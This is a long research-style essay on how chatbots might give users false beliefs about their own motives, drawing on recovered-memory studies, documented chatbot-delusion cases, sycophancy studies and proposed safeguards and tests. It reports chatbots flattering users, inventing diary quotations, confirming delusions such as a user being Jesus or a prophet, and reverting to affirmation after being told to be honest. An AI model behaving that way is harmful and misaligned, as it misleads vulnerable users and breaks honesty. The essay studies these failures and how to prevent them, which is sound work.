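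Joseph de Rivera studied the accounts of 56 retractors to find different routes to a false memory. In 23 cases, the person seemed to have trusted the therapist completely and given up their own judgment. Ten people seemed to have been looking for a story that explained their problems, and the therapist helped them build one. Two had mainly adopted the role of survivor, and the rest combined these routes. Nora is most like the people looking for a story. She wants an explanation and only needs one that fits, so she doesn't have to regard the chatbot as an authority.

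Retractors, people who come to reject a memory they had recovered, usually took longer to give up the memory than they had taken to recover it. The reason they gave most often was outside evidence, such as media reports about similar cases. One retractor argued with a new therapist who doubted her story, and changed her mind only after a pastor also told her that nothing had happened. In another study, retractors rated their belief in the event at 6.1 on average before they withdrew it and 2.6 afterwards, but the strength of their recollection didn't change significantly. If that holds for other memories, Nora could decide that her chatbot was wrong about the humiliating meeting and still picture the meeting vividly.

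Otgaar and colleagues acknowledge that these accounts also rely on memory, so a retractor's current beliefs may affect how she recalls being misled by a therapist. Retractors are also a minority. In a survey of 1,847 families who said they had been falsely accused, 8% of the accusers had withdrawn the accusation.

A few cases have better evidence. In 1991 a court sentenced Melvin Quinney to 20 years in prison, largely on the testimony of his ten-year-old son, John Parker. Parker had at first denied any abuse, but family, friends and psychologists kept suggesting it. He retracted his testimony in 2014, and his father was cleared in 2023. More recently, an Italian court found a psychotherapist guilty of causing serious psychological injury by encouraging false memories of sexual abuse. Memory experts identified the suggestive techniques from recordings of the sessions. Few therapy clients have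 such recordings, but chatbot users often have a complete transcript.

### The dispute over repressed memory

Otgaar and colleagues, like Radcliffe and Patihis, are sceptical of repression. They argue that people generally remember traumatic events well, even after a long time. When someone seems not to, the reason may be ordinary forgetting, very young age at the time or an unwillingness to talk about it. They also object that nobody can test a claim about a memory that is supposed to be both intact and out of reach.

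Those who think people can lose access to traumatic memories point out that the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual lists *dissociative amnesia*, an inability to recall events from one's own life, usually traumatic or stressful ones. They also cite a 1994 study by Linda Meyer Williams, who interviewed 129 women about 17 years after a hospital had recorded that they were sexually abused as children. Of these, 38% didn't report the recorded abuse. Sceptics reply that some had been very young at the time of the abuse and others may have chosen not to mention it. In a 2003 study by Gail Goodman and colleagues, more than 80% of 175 people with documented histories of abuse reported it.

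A recovered memory can be true even if repression doesn't exist. Someone may have talked about abuse years ago and forgotten doing so, or may always have remembered an event but only later understood that it was abuse. In a French survey of 3,346 people, about a third of those who reported recovering a memory said they had always remembered the event and had reinterpreted it. Of the memories that people said they had previously been unaware of, 90% had come back outside therapy.

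Recovered memories of abuse seem less likely to be corroborated if they came back in therapy. In 2007 Elke Geraerts and colleagues looked for independent evidence of abuse, such as another victim of the same person. They found it for 45% of people who had always remembered the abuse and 37% of those who had recovered the memory outside therapy, but for nobody who had recovered it in therapy. That last group was small, and a lack of corroboration doesn't make a memory false. Still, the result supports the sceptics' concern about suggestion, but not the view that recovered memories in general are false.

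Belief in repression remains common among therapists. Radcliffe and Patihis surveyed 178 UK mental health professionals and found that more than 78% believed in it to some degree. In an earlier review of international surveys, the figure for clinical psychologists was 61% in the 1990s and 76% since 2010. Therapists can hold this belief without hypnotising clients or searching for memories, but many raise the subject with them. Half of the Italian therapists in one survey sometimes told patients that they might have traumatic memories they were unaware of. In a survey of 2,326 US adults, people were 20 times as likely to report recovering a memory of abuse in therapy if their therapist had discussed repressed memories. Some therapists may have raised the subject because they already suspected abuse, so the suggestion may not explain the whole difference.

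### Insights that help without being true

Recovered-memory therapy often made people's lives worse, so it may seem that harmful explanations are likely to be false and helpful ones true. Sigmund Freud similarly treated a cure as evidence that an interpretation was right. He argued that an interpretation would resolve a patient's conflicts only if it matched something real in the patient.

The philosopher David Jopling rejects this in *Talking Cures and Placebo Effects* (2008). He argues that an insight can work like a placebo. A false explanation may still give a client hope, make her troubles feel manageable and strengthen her bond with the therapist, and she will experience it as a discovery. Therapies based on conflicting theories often help people about equally. If one therapist traces a man's anxiety to his mother and another to his habits of thought, he might improve with either, but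 they can't both be right about the main cause.

Nora's relief at the chatbot's explanation is therefore no evidence for it if a false one would have relieved her just as much.

Jopling's argument doesn't show that insights in therapy are usually false. True insights might help for longer because they identify what a person needs to change. If Nora quit because of the commute, the explanation about judgment may comfort her all summer, but it may then lead her to choose a job for its gentle manager and accept a 90-minute train journey.

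### A psychiatrist's diary

Thomas Insel, who directed the US National Institute of Mental Health from 2002 to 2015, gave ChatGPT far more evidence about himself than Nora gave her chatbot. In *I Shared 266 Pages of My Life with ChatGPT* (Insel, 2025), he describes uploading 12 years of his diary, about 150,000 words, and asking for its themes. ChatGPT replied with "The Evolving Self", a 1,400-word essay about his development "from driven intellect to reflective wisdom". Insel was so flattered that it took him a day to realise the essay was "utter nonsense".

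None of the supporting quotations appeared in the diary. The essay also referred to 1,500 pages, but he had uploaded 266. Much of the diary consisted of mundane notes and worries about ageing, which hardly featured in the essay. When he asked about only 2014 and 2015, ChatGPT gave essentially the same conclusion, although by its own account he had needed another decade to reach it.

Other people could copy that last check. If an interpretation stays the same when most of the evidence is removed, it probably didn't depend much on that evidence. Insel thinks ChatGPT was working out what he wanted to hear. The explanation may be simpler. A story about ambition maturing into wisdom would please almost anyone who has kept a diary into later life, like the statements in Forer's personality sketch.

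The case is unusually good evidence that the essay was false, because the diary shows that the quotations were invented. It is weaker evidence that such beliefs last, since Insel stopped believing the essay within a day. But he knew what was in his diary and had spent a career in psychiatry. Someone who had forgotten most of her entries from 2014 might have kept the essay, reread it and gone on believing it.

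### A babysitter, a soulmate and a secret mission

In a May 2025 *Rolling Stone* article, Miles Klee reported a woman's account that her estranged husband had told her AI helped him recover a repressed memory of a babysitter trying to drown him when he was a toddler. She also said that he considered himself statistically the luckiest man on earth and feared that people were watching him. The story about the memory has been widely repeated and, if accurate, would directly link chatbots to recovered-memory therapy.

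The article included no transcript of the conversation about the babysitter and no independent evidence about what had happened. The chatbot may have suggested the memory, or the man may have brought it up himself. The babysitter may even have tried to drown him. The story shows only that a man reportedly credited AI with recovering a memory.

Other cases are better documented. Michigan Public (2026) describes a man named James who believed his chatbot was sentient and spent $900 on a computer to free it from OpenAI. Allan Brooks, from Toronto, contacted government authorities in the US and Canada about cybersecurity threats that ChatGPT said he had discovered. He began to doubt the claims when nobody replied, and stopped believing them when Google's Gemini told him they were impossible.

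Micky Small, a 54-year-old writer in Los Angeles, went to a beach in April 2025 for a sunset date with someone named Aven, according to CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* (2026). Nobody came. ChatGPT later told her again that her soulmate was coming, this time to a bookstore, but nobody came there either. When she accused the chatbot of betraying her, it replied that perhaps it was "just the voice that betrayed you", according to OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026). This confession is no more reliable than the promise, because a confession was a likely way for the conversation to continue after her accusation.

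Michael Lines sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had convinced him that he was Jesus and later that he should attempt suicide. Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026) reports that, according to the logs, ChatGPT persisted even after he told it he was worried about being delusional. His allegations have not been established in court.

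James and Brooks probably believed what they said, since they spent money or approached the authorities because of it. But their beliefs were about a special role or discovery, and none of these cases was mainly about why someone had acted in a particular way. Events could also disprove some of the beliefs. Small could see that nobody had come to the beach, but Nora will have no such clear evidence that she was wrong about her resignation.

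Some people in such cases were already ill or vulnerable. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists published cases, including an adult with bipolar disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder, and a 41-year-old man who had previously had a drug-induced psychosis and was barely sleeping. A chatbot might cause a delusion in such a person, make one worse or merely supply its subject. Joseph Pierre and colleagues have described a patient whose psychosis was new, so earlier psychosis can't explain every case.

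Counts of such cases are weak evidence of how common they are. The Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel harmed by AI, had documented almost 300 by early 2026, according to Chandra and colleagues. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 accounts of harm, 95 from users and 90 from partners, relatives and others. Of these, 102 involved delusions, most commonly that the AI was conscious (46%).

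People report a case like this because something has gone visibly wrong, so these reports will over-represent dramatic beliefs. A man who wrongly concludes that he left his wife because he fears intimacy has no reason to contact a support group. Reports of harm would miss false beliefs like his even if they were common.

### The chat logs of 19 people

Chat logs are better evidence than recollections because they show what the chatbot said and whether the chatbot or the user raised an idea first. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who had been harmed while using chatbots. Mehta and colleagues, whose model of the feedback loop appears in the theory section, used logs from the same group, so the two studies don't independently confirm each other.

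The researchers defined 28 types of message content, such as a claim that the chatbot is sentient, and used a language model to check every message for each type. The model classified 15.5% of users' messages as showing delusional thinking. It classified 37.5% of the chatbot's messages as telling users that they or their ideas had great significance, and 36.3% as summarising what users had said.

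Moore and colleagues count these summaries as sycophancy. This is debatable, because counsellors also repeat what clients say to show they have understood. The risk is greater when a summary adds something. The researchers often saw the chatbot rephrase a remark, extend it and then praise the user for the result. When one user suggested that an inability to feel stillness might prevent an AI from being sentient, the chatbot called this a "huge potential angle" in AI research and philosophy. Nora's chatbot did the same on a smaller scale when it treated one rewritten email as a pattern.

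Mehta and colleagues estimated how long the user's and the chatbot's influence on each other lasted. A delusional message from a user had a strong effect on the chatbot's next reply, but this effect faded quickly. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but faded more slowly, and after about two turns it was the stronger one.

All these figures depend on labels that are often wrong. When Mehta and colleagues checked a sample by hand, most human raters rejected about a third of the "delusional" labels that the software had given to user messages. Belief is also hard to tell from play. One of Moore's participants began by writing fiction with a chatbot and ended up believing that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters. The log contains similar sentences from before and after that change, so the words alone may not show when it happened.

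The study can't show how often chatbots lead to delusions, because the researchers excluded logs with no sign of delusions. It also can't show that the chatbot's behaviour was unusual, because it had no comparison group of unharmed users.

### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

The largest study, the Anthropic-led *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), avoids this selection problem. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 and looked for *disempowerment*, meaning that a conversation led someone to hold inaccurate beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values.

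One Claude model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest using a scale for distorted beliefs.

| Rating | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| None | Gives accurate information, corrects misunderstandings and admits uncertainty |
| Mild | Flatters the user or lets a minor factual error pass |
| Moderate | Supports questionable beliefs, fails to challenge misperceptions or gives biased information |
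| Severe | Confirms delusional beliefs or gives fabricated information |

These ratings measure the potential for a distorted belief, not whether the user formed one. Severe cases made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers also looked for signs that users had adopted a distorted belief, such as saying "you've opened my eyes" or acting on the belief. They found these signs in 0.048% of conversations, or about one in 2,100.

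About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk rating for at least one of the three kinds of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

The distorted beliefs were most often about what other people thought or felt, but beliefs about the user's own identity and abilities were also common. In one group of conversations, Claude used phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "YOU ARE" to support people who said they were prophets or divine beings. Claude usually agreed with something the user already believed, or sounded more certain than it had reason to be, and it rarely invented facts. This looks more like strengthening beliefs than implanting them, although users often built further claims on Claude's replies.

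When the rates are this low, small errors matter. If the software wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the reported figure. Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of human judgments, but a check of 350 ratings can't rule out an error that rare. The first filter erred in the other direction, discarding about a tenth of the relevant conversations. The study also looked at each conversation separately, so it would miss someone who realised a week later that Claude had misled her.

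It would also probably miss a conversation like Nora's. Her chatbot suggested a plausible motive, phrased it as a question and got no recorded fact wrong. Someone reading the transcript couldn't know that she had really quit over the commute, and might rate the conversation "none" or "mild". So the figure of one in 2,100 is a poor estimate of how often people leave a conversation with an ordinary false belief about themselves.

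Users' ratings wouldn't reveal the problem either. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with signs of an adopted false belief got more approval than average. Approval was much lower when people had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, for example by sending a message it had written and later feeling that "it wasn't me". A false belief that people have accepted is harder for them to notice than a message that doesn't sound like them, because it feels like any other belief.

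Some conversations with Claude took place before the user made a decision. In one group, Claude called users' colleagues "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side, and users made decisions on that basis, including resigning. If Nora had asked a chatbot about her manager in February, and it had persuaded her that a fair man was a bully, she might have resigned because of it. In June, she would be right to say that she had left because she thought he was bullying her. Her false belief would be about him, not about why she left, because the chatbot would have given her the motive as well as the explanation.

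## Safeguards and the evidence for them

A safeguard could interrupt any of the five steps by which a chatbot might give Nora a false belief about why she resigned. Nobody seems to have tested a safeguard on beliefs about motives. The evidence comes from research on witnesses, personal conflicts, factual questions and delusions, and some of the most obvious safeguards are only proposals.

| Step | Possible safeguard | Evidence so far |
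|---|---|---|
| Nora has no clear record of the cause | Write down events early | Experiments with witnesses |
| The chatbot offers a motive | Ask open questions | Experiments with witnesses, trials of AI interviewers |
| Nora finds supporting memories | Consider several motives | Proposal, no direct test |
| The chatbot affirms what she finds | Make models agree less, warn users, let users check claims | Experiments on other kinds of belief |
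| Nora forgets whose idea it was | Mark the chatbot's interpretations in summaries and stored memory | Proposal, no direct test |

### An early record

If Nora had written a description in March of her last weeks at the firm, she could have compared it with the chatbot's story in June. Writing it might also have helped her remember. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025), a scripted chatbot took a quick first account from witnesses to a mock crime. Giving this account improved their memory in a later, longer interview with a person.

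Nora should record events in her diary, such as when she got home and what her manager said, and leave out her reasons. The students who analysed their reasons for liking a poster changed their minds about it, so listing her reasons could mislead her even without a chatbot. If she kept no diary, her emails and calendar may still show what happened and when.

### Open questions

Researchers who study interviews with child witnesses classify questions by how much of the answer each one supplies. The categories and advice below come from *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2025). The examples are questions a chatbot might ask Nora.

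| Type of question | Example | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | "Tell me about the day you resigned." | Use as much as possible |
| Cued invitation | "You mentioned your manager. Tell me more about that." | Use often |
| Directive | "When did you write the letter?" | Use only if open questions don't produce the detail |
| Option-posing | "Were you angry with your manager?" | Use rarely |
| Suggestive | "That must have felt like being a child again." | Avoid |

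Open questions reliably produce longer and fuller answers than specific ones, according to *Narrative Practice in Investigative Interviews of Individuals With Intellectual Disability*. Open questions are also central to the cognitive interview, a police method in which witnesses picture the scene again and report everything they can. In 1999 Günter Köhnken and colleagues combined 55 comparisons of this method with ordinary interviews. They found that it mainly helped witnesses remember more. Witnesses recalled many more correct details (by 0.87 standard deviations) and slightly more wrong ones (0.28), and 85% of the details they reported were correct, compared with 82% in ordinary interviews.

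For Nora, more may be what matters, because her chatbot's story left out the commute. Here are its replies from June, with non-leading alternatives.

| What the chatbot wrote | A non-leading version |
|---|---|
| "It sounds as if being corrected in public took you back to never being good enough at home." | "Tell me about the day you decided to resign, from when you got up." |
| "Could leaving have been a way to stop being judged?" | "What happened after that?" |
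| "That fits the same pattern. You were protecting yourself from judgment, and leaving was the last step." | "You said you rewrote an email four times. Tell me more about that afternoon." |

Starting from when she got up lets her bring up the commute without the chatbot mentioning it. "Was the journey wearing you out?" would be leading even if the commute was the real reason. The last question in the right-hand column can also steer her, because the chatbot chose to ask about the email rather than something else she said. An elicitation interviewer would avoid some of this steering by returning repeatedly to the same moment.

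### AI interviewers that try to follow the rules

Sun and colleagues showed 78 children aged six to eight a film that included behaviour someone could mistake for abuse. A researcher then presented questions written by ChatGPT to 40 of the children, and untrained adults questioned the other 38. Recommended questions drew more correct information whoever asked them, and ChatGPT used the same proportion of recommended questions as the adults. Its interviews produced less false information overall only because it asked fewer questions; the amount per question didn't differ.

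A model can mostly follow interviewing guidelines in a written task and still break them in conversation. In *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing* (Järvilehto, Sun and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 wrote follow-up questions to written excerpts from interviews. It used open invitations 67.8% of the time, compared with 5.4% for psychologists. It then conducted 16 live ten-minute interviews with simulated children, with the instruction "Do not ever ask leading questions." About a third of its questions were recommended (an average of 8.7 recommended and 17.7 non-recommended per interview), compared with nearly three-quarters of those asked by professionals (18.8 recommended and 6.8 non-recommended).

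That comparison is rough because software classified GPT-4's questions while people classified the professionals', and the software's labels matched human coders' on only about three-quarters of questions. The "non-recommended" category also includes repeated and yes-or-no questions, not just suggestive ones. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may do better.

Still, a newer model had similar problems. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) told a 2025 voice version of GPT-4o to interview 15 people about their use of AI, asking one question at a time. Of its turns that contained a question, 28.7% contained two or more, and people often answered only the first. Just 4.9% of all its turns included a request for an example or more detail. Many of its acknowledgements also judged the answer, which can introduce affirmation into an otherwise open interview.

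The most careful attempt at a safeguard so far gives the model a procedure to follow before each reply, as well as rules. In *Capturing Inner Experience At Scale*, Carmon, Bersch and colleagues (2026) describe an AI interviewer they built for Descriptive Experience Sampling, a method in which a beeper sounds at random and people describe what was in their minds at that instant. Russell Hurlburt, who invented the method, helped design the interviewer.

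1. It rates the person's last message on up to eleven qualities, such as whether they separate what they experienced from what they merely know or infer.
2. It updates a list of what is established, uncertain or ruled out. New information starts as uncertain.
3. It chooses the weakest points to clarify.
4. It asks one question in the person's own words, without assuming what the answer will contain.

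The instructions tell the AI not to confirm the person's interpretations, give generic praise or argue when the person says "I don't know". They also tell it not to mistake fluency for insight, so it should give little weight to a confident "I was thinking about my brother" until the person adds concrete detail. An earlier version, which only imitated Hurlburt's transcripts, accepted answers too easily and tended to please people.

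Carmon and colleagues have not yet compared the interviews with those conducted by an expert. The method is also used to find out what was in someone's mind at one instant, usually moments or hours earlier. Nora wants to know what led to a decision that may have built up over weeks, and she might not learn that even from an accurate description of every moment.

### Several motives instead of one

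Nora searched her memory for times she felt judged and recalled the rewritten email. A chatbot could slow her down by asking what else might explain her resignation and how well each memory fits each explanation.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that she gives judgment a probability of 0.2, the commute 0.5 and everything else 0.3. She thinks she would be about equally likely to remember rewriting the email in each case, say 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. By Bayes' rule, the probability of judgment rises only from 0.20 to 0.24. Now suppose she also remembers that she started reading job advertisements the week after she moved flat, and puts the chances of that at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3. Judgment falls to about 0.11 and the commute rises to 0.71. The second memory matters more because its probability varies more between the explanations.

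Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* that chatbots could include several perspectives or ask more questions, but they tested neither. The 1,500-person experiment on decisions provides some indirect support, since opposing arguments brought people's choices closer together.

Developers can instruct a model to offer alternatives. One prompt in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tells the model to treat the user's claims as hypotheses and to point out missing evidence and stronger interpretations. Nora needed the model to treat its own interpretations as hypotheses too, but the prompt doesn't include that instruction.

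A list of motives also has the weakness of any option-posing question, which interviewers would recognise. If a chatbot offers judgment, boredom and pay, Nora may pick one of them even though she left over the commute. The chatbot would have to add "or something else" and treat it as a real possibility, for instance by asking about it first.

Another untested proposal is for the chatbot to state its uncertainty. It could accurately tell Nora, "I'm guessing from three things you've told me." But a week later, she might remember the guess and forget that it was a guess.

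### Models that agree less

Simple instructions can make a model much less sycophantic about facts. *The Silicon Mirror* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 437 questions designed to invite false answers, and 9.6% of its answers were sycophantic. Telling the model to be truthful cut this to 2.1%, and a more complicated system that adjusts the model's behaviour during the conversation cut it to 1.4%. The same system cut a Gemini model's rate from 46.0% to 14.2%.

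Those questions had known answers. A model told to be truthful can reject a myth about history because its training data includes the correction, but that data contains nothing about Nora's resignation. A truthful model can also mislead through its choice of which facts to present, as Chandra and colleagues found in their simulations.

The effect of instructions may also fade. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, tested small sets of conversations between AI models and simulated users with delusional ideas. When told to be honest or asked to assess their own behaviour, the models clearly disagreed with the user, but they went back to affirming the user within a few turns. The same models criticised the same claims correctly when given them outside the conversation.

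Luthra suggests that the model follows its own earlier replies, though this explanation is untested. It fits the chat logs that Mehta and colleagues analysed, in which the chatbot most strongly influenced its own later messages. If the explanation is right, Nora could get a more independent reply by opening a new conversation with memory switched off and asking what evidence would count for and against the idea that someone in her position left to escape judgment. The reply would still rely on her account, so it could not independently confirm why she left.

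Developers can stop a chatbot from confirming a user's premises without making it cold. *Lost in Delusion* distinguishes emotional validation from accepting those premises. In conversations about delusions, between 73% and 81% of the open-source models' validating replies also confirmed the delusion or enabled harm, compared with less than 5% for both commercial models. Longer runs of accepting the user's premises were correlated with fewer safety interventions in those conversations (-0.44), but with slightly more when the user was distressed but not delusional (0.26).

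"Those meetings sound exhausting" and "You were protecting yourself from judgment" are therefore different replies, although both are kind. Training a model to keep them apart may take effort. Ibrahim and colleagues cite their earlier work in *Nature*, in which training models to be warmer could make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

### Warning labels

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether users who know about sycophancy can protect themselves from it. They had 2,610 people each discuss a real conflict with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model had the same instructions that Cheng and colleagues had used to make it take the user's side. Three groups saw a banner above the chat throughout, each with a different message, and a fourth group saw no banner.

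- The basic label said that the chatbot was AI, not human.
- The sycophancy label added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The strongest label also said that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The basic label had no detectable effect on any measure. The other two lowered people's trust in the chatbot, how objective they thought it was and how likely they were to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. They didn't make people feel less understood, and they didn't significantly change how right people thought they had been or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

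The title says that labels don't shift the chatbot's influence, which goes slightly further than the results. Before the experiment, the researchers decided to call an effect negligible only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. The plausible range of improvement in the measure of how right people felt reached 0.19 with the sycophancy label and 0.20 with the strongest label, so a small benefit remains possible. The study also had no group with an ordinary chatbot, so it can't show what share of the harm such a benefit would remove.

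One explanation the researchers offer is that a label changes what people think of the chatbot, while the chatbot influences them by making them feel understood. Another is that people believe a warning applies to other users rather than to them. Nora, for example, might read that chatbots flatter people and still conclude that hers had been unusually perceptive.

Warnings have worked better in research on memory. In 2014 Hartmut Blank and Céline Launay reviewed 25 studies in which researchers warned witnesses, after the event, that they had received false information. The warnings cut the misinformation effect to less than half its usual size on average. A witness who gets such a warning learns that a particular account contained errors, and may still have a memory of the event to go back to. A permanent banner can't show which reply is wrong, and Nora has no clear memory of her motive.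 In other studies, warnings helped people resist a chatbot's political arguments but didn't help people who were writing with a biased assistant.

A warning that reduces false beliefs can still do harm if it makes people doubt true and false suggestions equally. Suppose chatbots suggest one motive to each of 100 people, 60 of the suggestions are true and 40 are false, and people accept 80% of each kind. Then 48 people hold a true belief and 32 hold a false one. A warning that halves acceptance of both kinds reduces these numbers to 24 and 16. It prevents half of the false beliefs but also half of the true ones, and 40% of the accepted motives are still false.

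### Tools for checking

A better tool would help people tell true suggestions from false ones. In a 2026 experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, 477 people asked a health chatbot a question and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. People found the chatbot more believable when it was more conversational. Some also saw a warning icon, an optional button for checking the answer, or a button they had to press before continuing. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that trust fell only among people who pressed a button.

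Nearly half of those who had the option to check did so. They may have been more sceptical to begin with, so the difference between them and those who didn't check doesn't show how much effect the checking itself had.

In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried showing readers how many of a text's claims had support. Each of 81 people read three short texts, some accurate and some invented, and rated each one from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual).

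| What readers saw beside the text | Accurate texts | Invented texts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| A "Made with AI" banner | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| A count of verified claims and their sources | 8.1 | 3.9 |

The count helped readers a great deal, but the researchers had set it by hand to be always right, so the readers' results show what a perfect tool could do. When the researchers ran an automatic version on 200 AI answers, it scored 0.54 at telling false answers from true ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

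No tool can look up why Nora resigned. She could check some events in the story, such as whether the public corrections came before she started looking for jobs. A count of verified claims could even make things worse. The chatbot's summary of her account might be marked "5 of 5 claims verified" because the manager, the father and the corrections were all real, even though it left out the commute.

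### Whose words are in the summary

A chatbot could help Nora remember that it, not she, came up with "judgment" by labelling the idea as its own. Many assistants now save notes about a user and draw on them in later conversations. If Nora's assistant saves "left her job to escape judgment", in July both the assistant and Nora may treat this as a fact about her. A more careful note might add that the assistant suggested "judgment".

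| Kind of entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Nora's words | "My manager corrected my reports in front of people." |
| Nora's words | "My commute doubled when I moved." |
| Assistant's interpretation, 10 June | Leaving may have been a way to stop being judged. |
| Nora's response | Agreed, and recalled rewriting an email |
| Still open | How much the commute mattered |

Summaries within a conversation could follow the same pattern, first listing everything she mentioned and then adding any interpretation separately. The AI would then be less likely to leave out the commute. This could matter often, because summaries were so common in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied.

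Carmon and colleagues' interviewer keeps a list that separates uncertain items from established ones, which is the closest thing to a working example. But motives need a stricter rule than experiences do. Nora agreed with the interpretation and supplied a concrete memory for it. That might be enough for the interpretation to be listed as established, but it should be recorded only as something she agreed with.

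Nobody has tested whether labels like these stop people from adopting a chatbot's ideas as their own. Participants in *The AI Memory Gap* often forgot whether an idea was theirs. A label would let them look it up, but only if they opened the record.

### What tests before release measure

Developers and researchers already test models for several kinds of harmful agreement, and the tests differ in what they count as a failure.

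| Type of test | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|
| Factual sycophancy | Endorsing an answer known to be false |
| Social sycophancy | Approving of harmful or unreasonable behaviour |
| Delusion tests | Confirming a delusion, enabling harm or failing to intervene |
| Interviewer tests | Asking leading or unclear questions |

*TrustMH-Bench* (2026), a set of mental health tests, includes life advice, family conflicts and statements about irresponsible or self-destructive behaviour. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) put models through delusional scenarios of 12 steps each and found that every model tested could reinforce delusions, though its researchers call the number of scenarios modest.

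None of these would necessarily catch Nora's chatbot, which didn't endorse a known falsehood, bad behaviour or a delusion. DarkBench, a 2025 test by Esben Kran and colleagues, comes closer in one respect, because it checks whether a model changes the meaning of a user's text when summarising or rephrasing it.

In *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) count the remarks in which an AI interviewer suggests an answer, makes an assumption or steers the person. They also built simulated participants and compared them with 450 real ones, who talked to five AI interviewers about weight management, Asian American identity or AI at work. An interviewer's results with simulated participants correlated strongly with its results with people, at an average of 0.86 across 12 measures that included the number of leading questions.

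Their simulated participants have a stored set of memories, which suggests a way to test for false motives.

1. Write a set of memories in which a long commute causes a resignation, and add a critical manager and a demanding father as distractions.
2. Let a simulated user with these memories ask an ordinary chatbot why she resigned.
3. Count how often the chatbot proposes a motive she hasn't mentioned, how often the motive is wrong, and how often its summary drops the commute.
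4. Have her agree, and see whether the chatbot becomes more certain.

Testing chatbots on simulated users would fill a gap, because each user's correct motive is specified in advance. But it would measure what chatbots say, not what people come to believe. Simulated users may also object too readily. Ivey and colleagues found that theirs said openly when a question made them uncomfortable, while people tended to keep quiet and mention it in a survey afterwards. If people are equally quiet about a wrong interpretation, the chatbot will treat their silence as agreement more often than the simulation predicts.

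Such a test should include stored memory. Stanford researchers replayed harmful conversations on various models, and they warn that they may have underestimated the problem, partly because the replays left out what a chatbot remembers from other conversations. Newer and larger models did not consistently do better in their tests.

### Laws and company rules

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only where this leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Under the preamble, the harm need not be intended. However, an honest but mistaken question about Nora's childhood is hardly a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, and she had made her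 decision three months earlier. The ban could matter if a company designed a chatbot to persuade users that they are lonely so that they would pay to spend more time with it.

Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that forbids companies to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for administrative and some supporting work, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy. The law applies regardless of intent, so it would cover an AI therapist that suggested a false motive by accident. It probably doesn't apply to a general chatbot that answers a question about a resignation, unless the chatbot's maker presents it as therapy.

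California's law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires a notice that the chatbot is AI when a reasonable person might think otherwise, a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and extra protection for minors. The notice closely resembles the basic label that had no detectable effect in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment. It may be worth having for other reasons, but the experiment provides no evidence that it would protect anyone from a false account of their motives.

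Developers' own rules go further, at least on paper. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, tells them not to be sycophantic and not to steer users towards an agenda by leaving things out. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says that Claude should not try to create false impressions, even through selective emphasis, and should express no more confidence than it has. The rule about confidence applies most clearly to Nora's case, because "You were protecting yourself from judgment" claims more than any chatbot could know. The rules about agendas and false impressions fit less well, because they concern what a model is trying to do, and Nora's chatbot left out the commute without any apparent aim.

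Publishing a rule does not guarantee that models follow it, so compliance has to be measured. GPT-4 was given a one-line ban on leading questions, but most of the questions it asked the simulated children were still of the wrong kind.

### What the safeguards cost

A chatbot that never offers interpretations will sometimes withhold a true one. If Nora did resign to escape judgment, the suggestion in June was useful, and months of being asked "What happened after that?" might not have led her to the same explanation. Most people who ask why they did something want an answer, and they can tire of questions quickly. In the interviews that Ivey and colleagues ran, repetition was the most common cause of a bad experience, and one person complained that the AI had asked the same question six times.

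Restating what people say also has benefits. The participants who talked to the voice version of GPT-4o felt that it was listening when it paraphrased their actual answers, but not when it used generic phrases. Banning summaries would remove this benefit along with the risk. It seems more sensible for a chatbot to let the user tell the whole story, repeat it without additions, and then offer an interpretation, marked as a guess, if the user wants one. That order is another untested proposal, although the students who had an elicitation interview before seeing the wrong photograph noticed more swaps.

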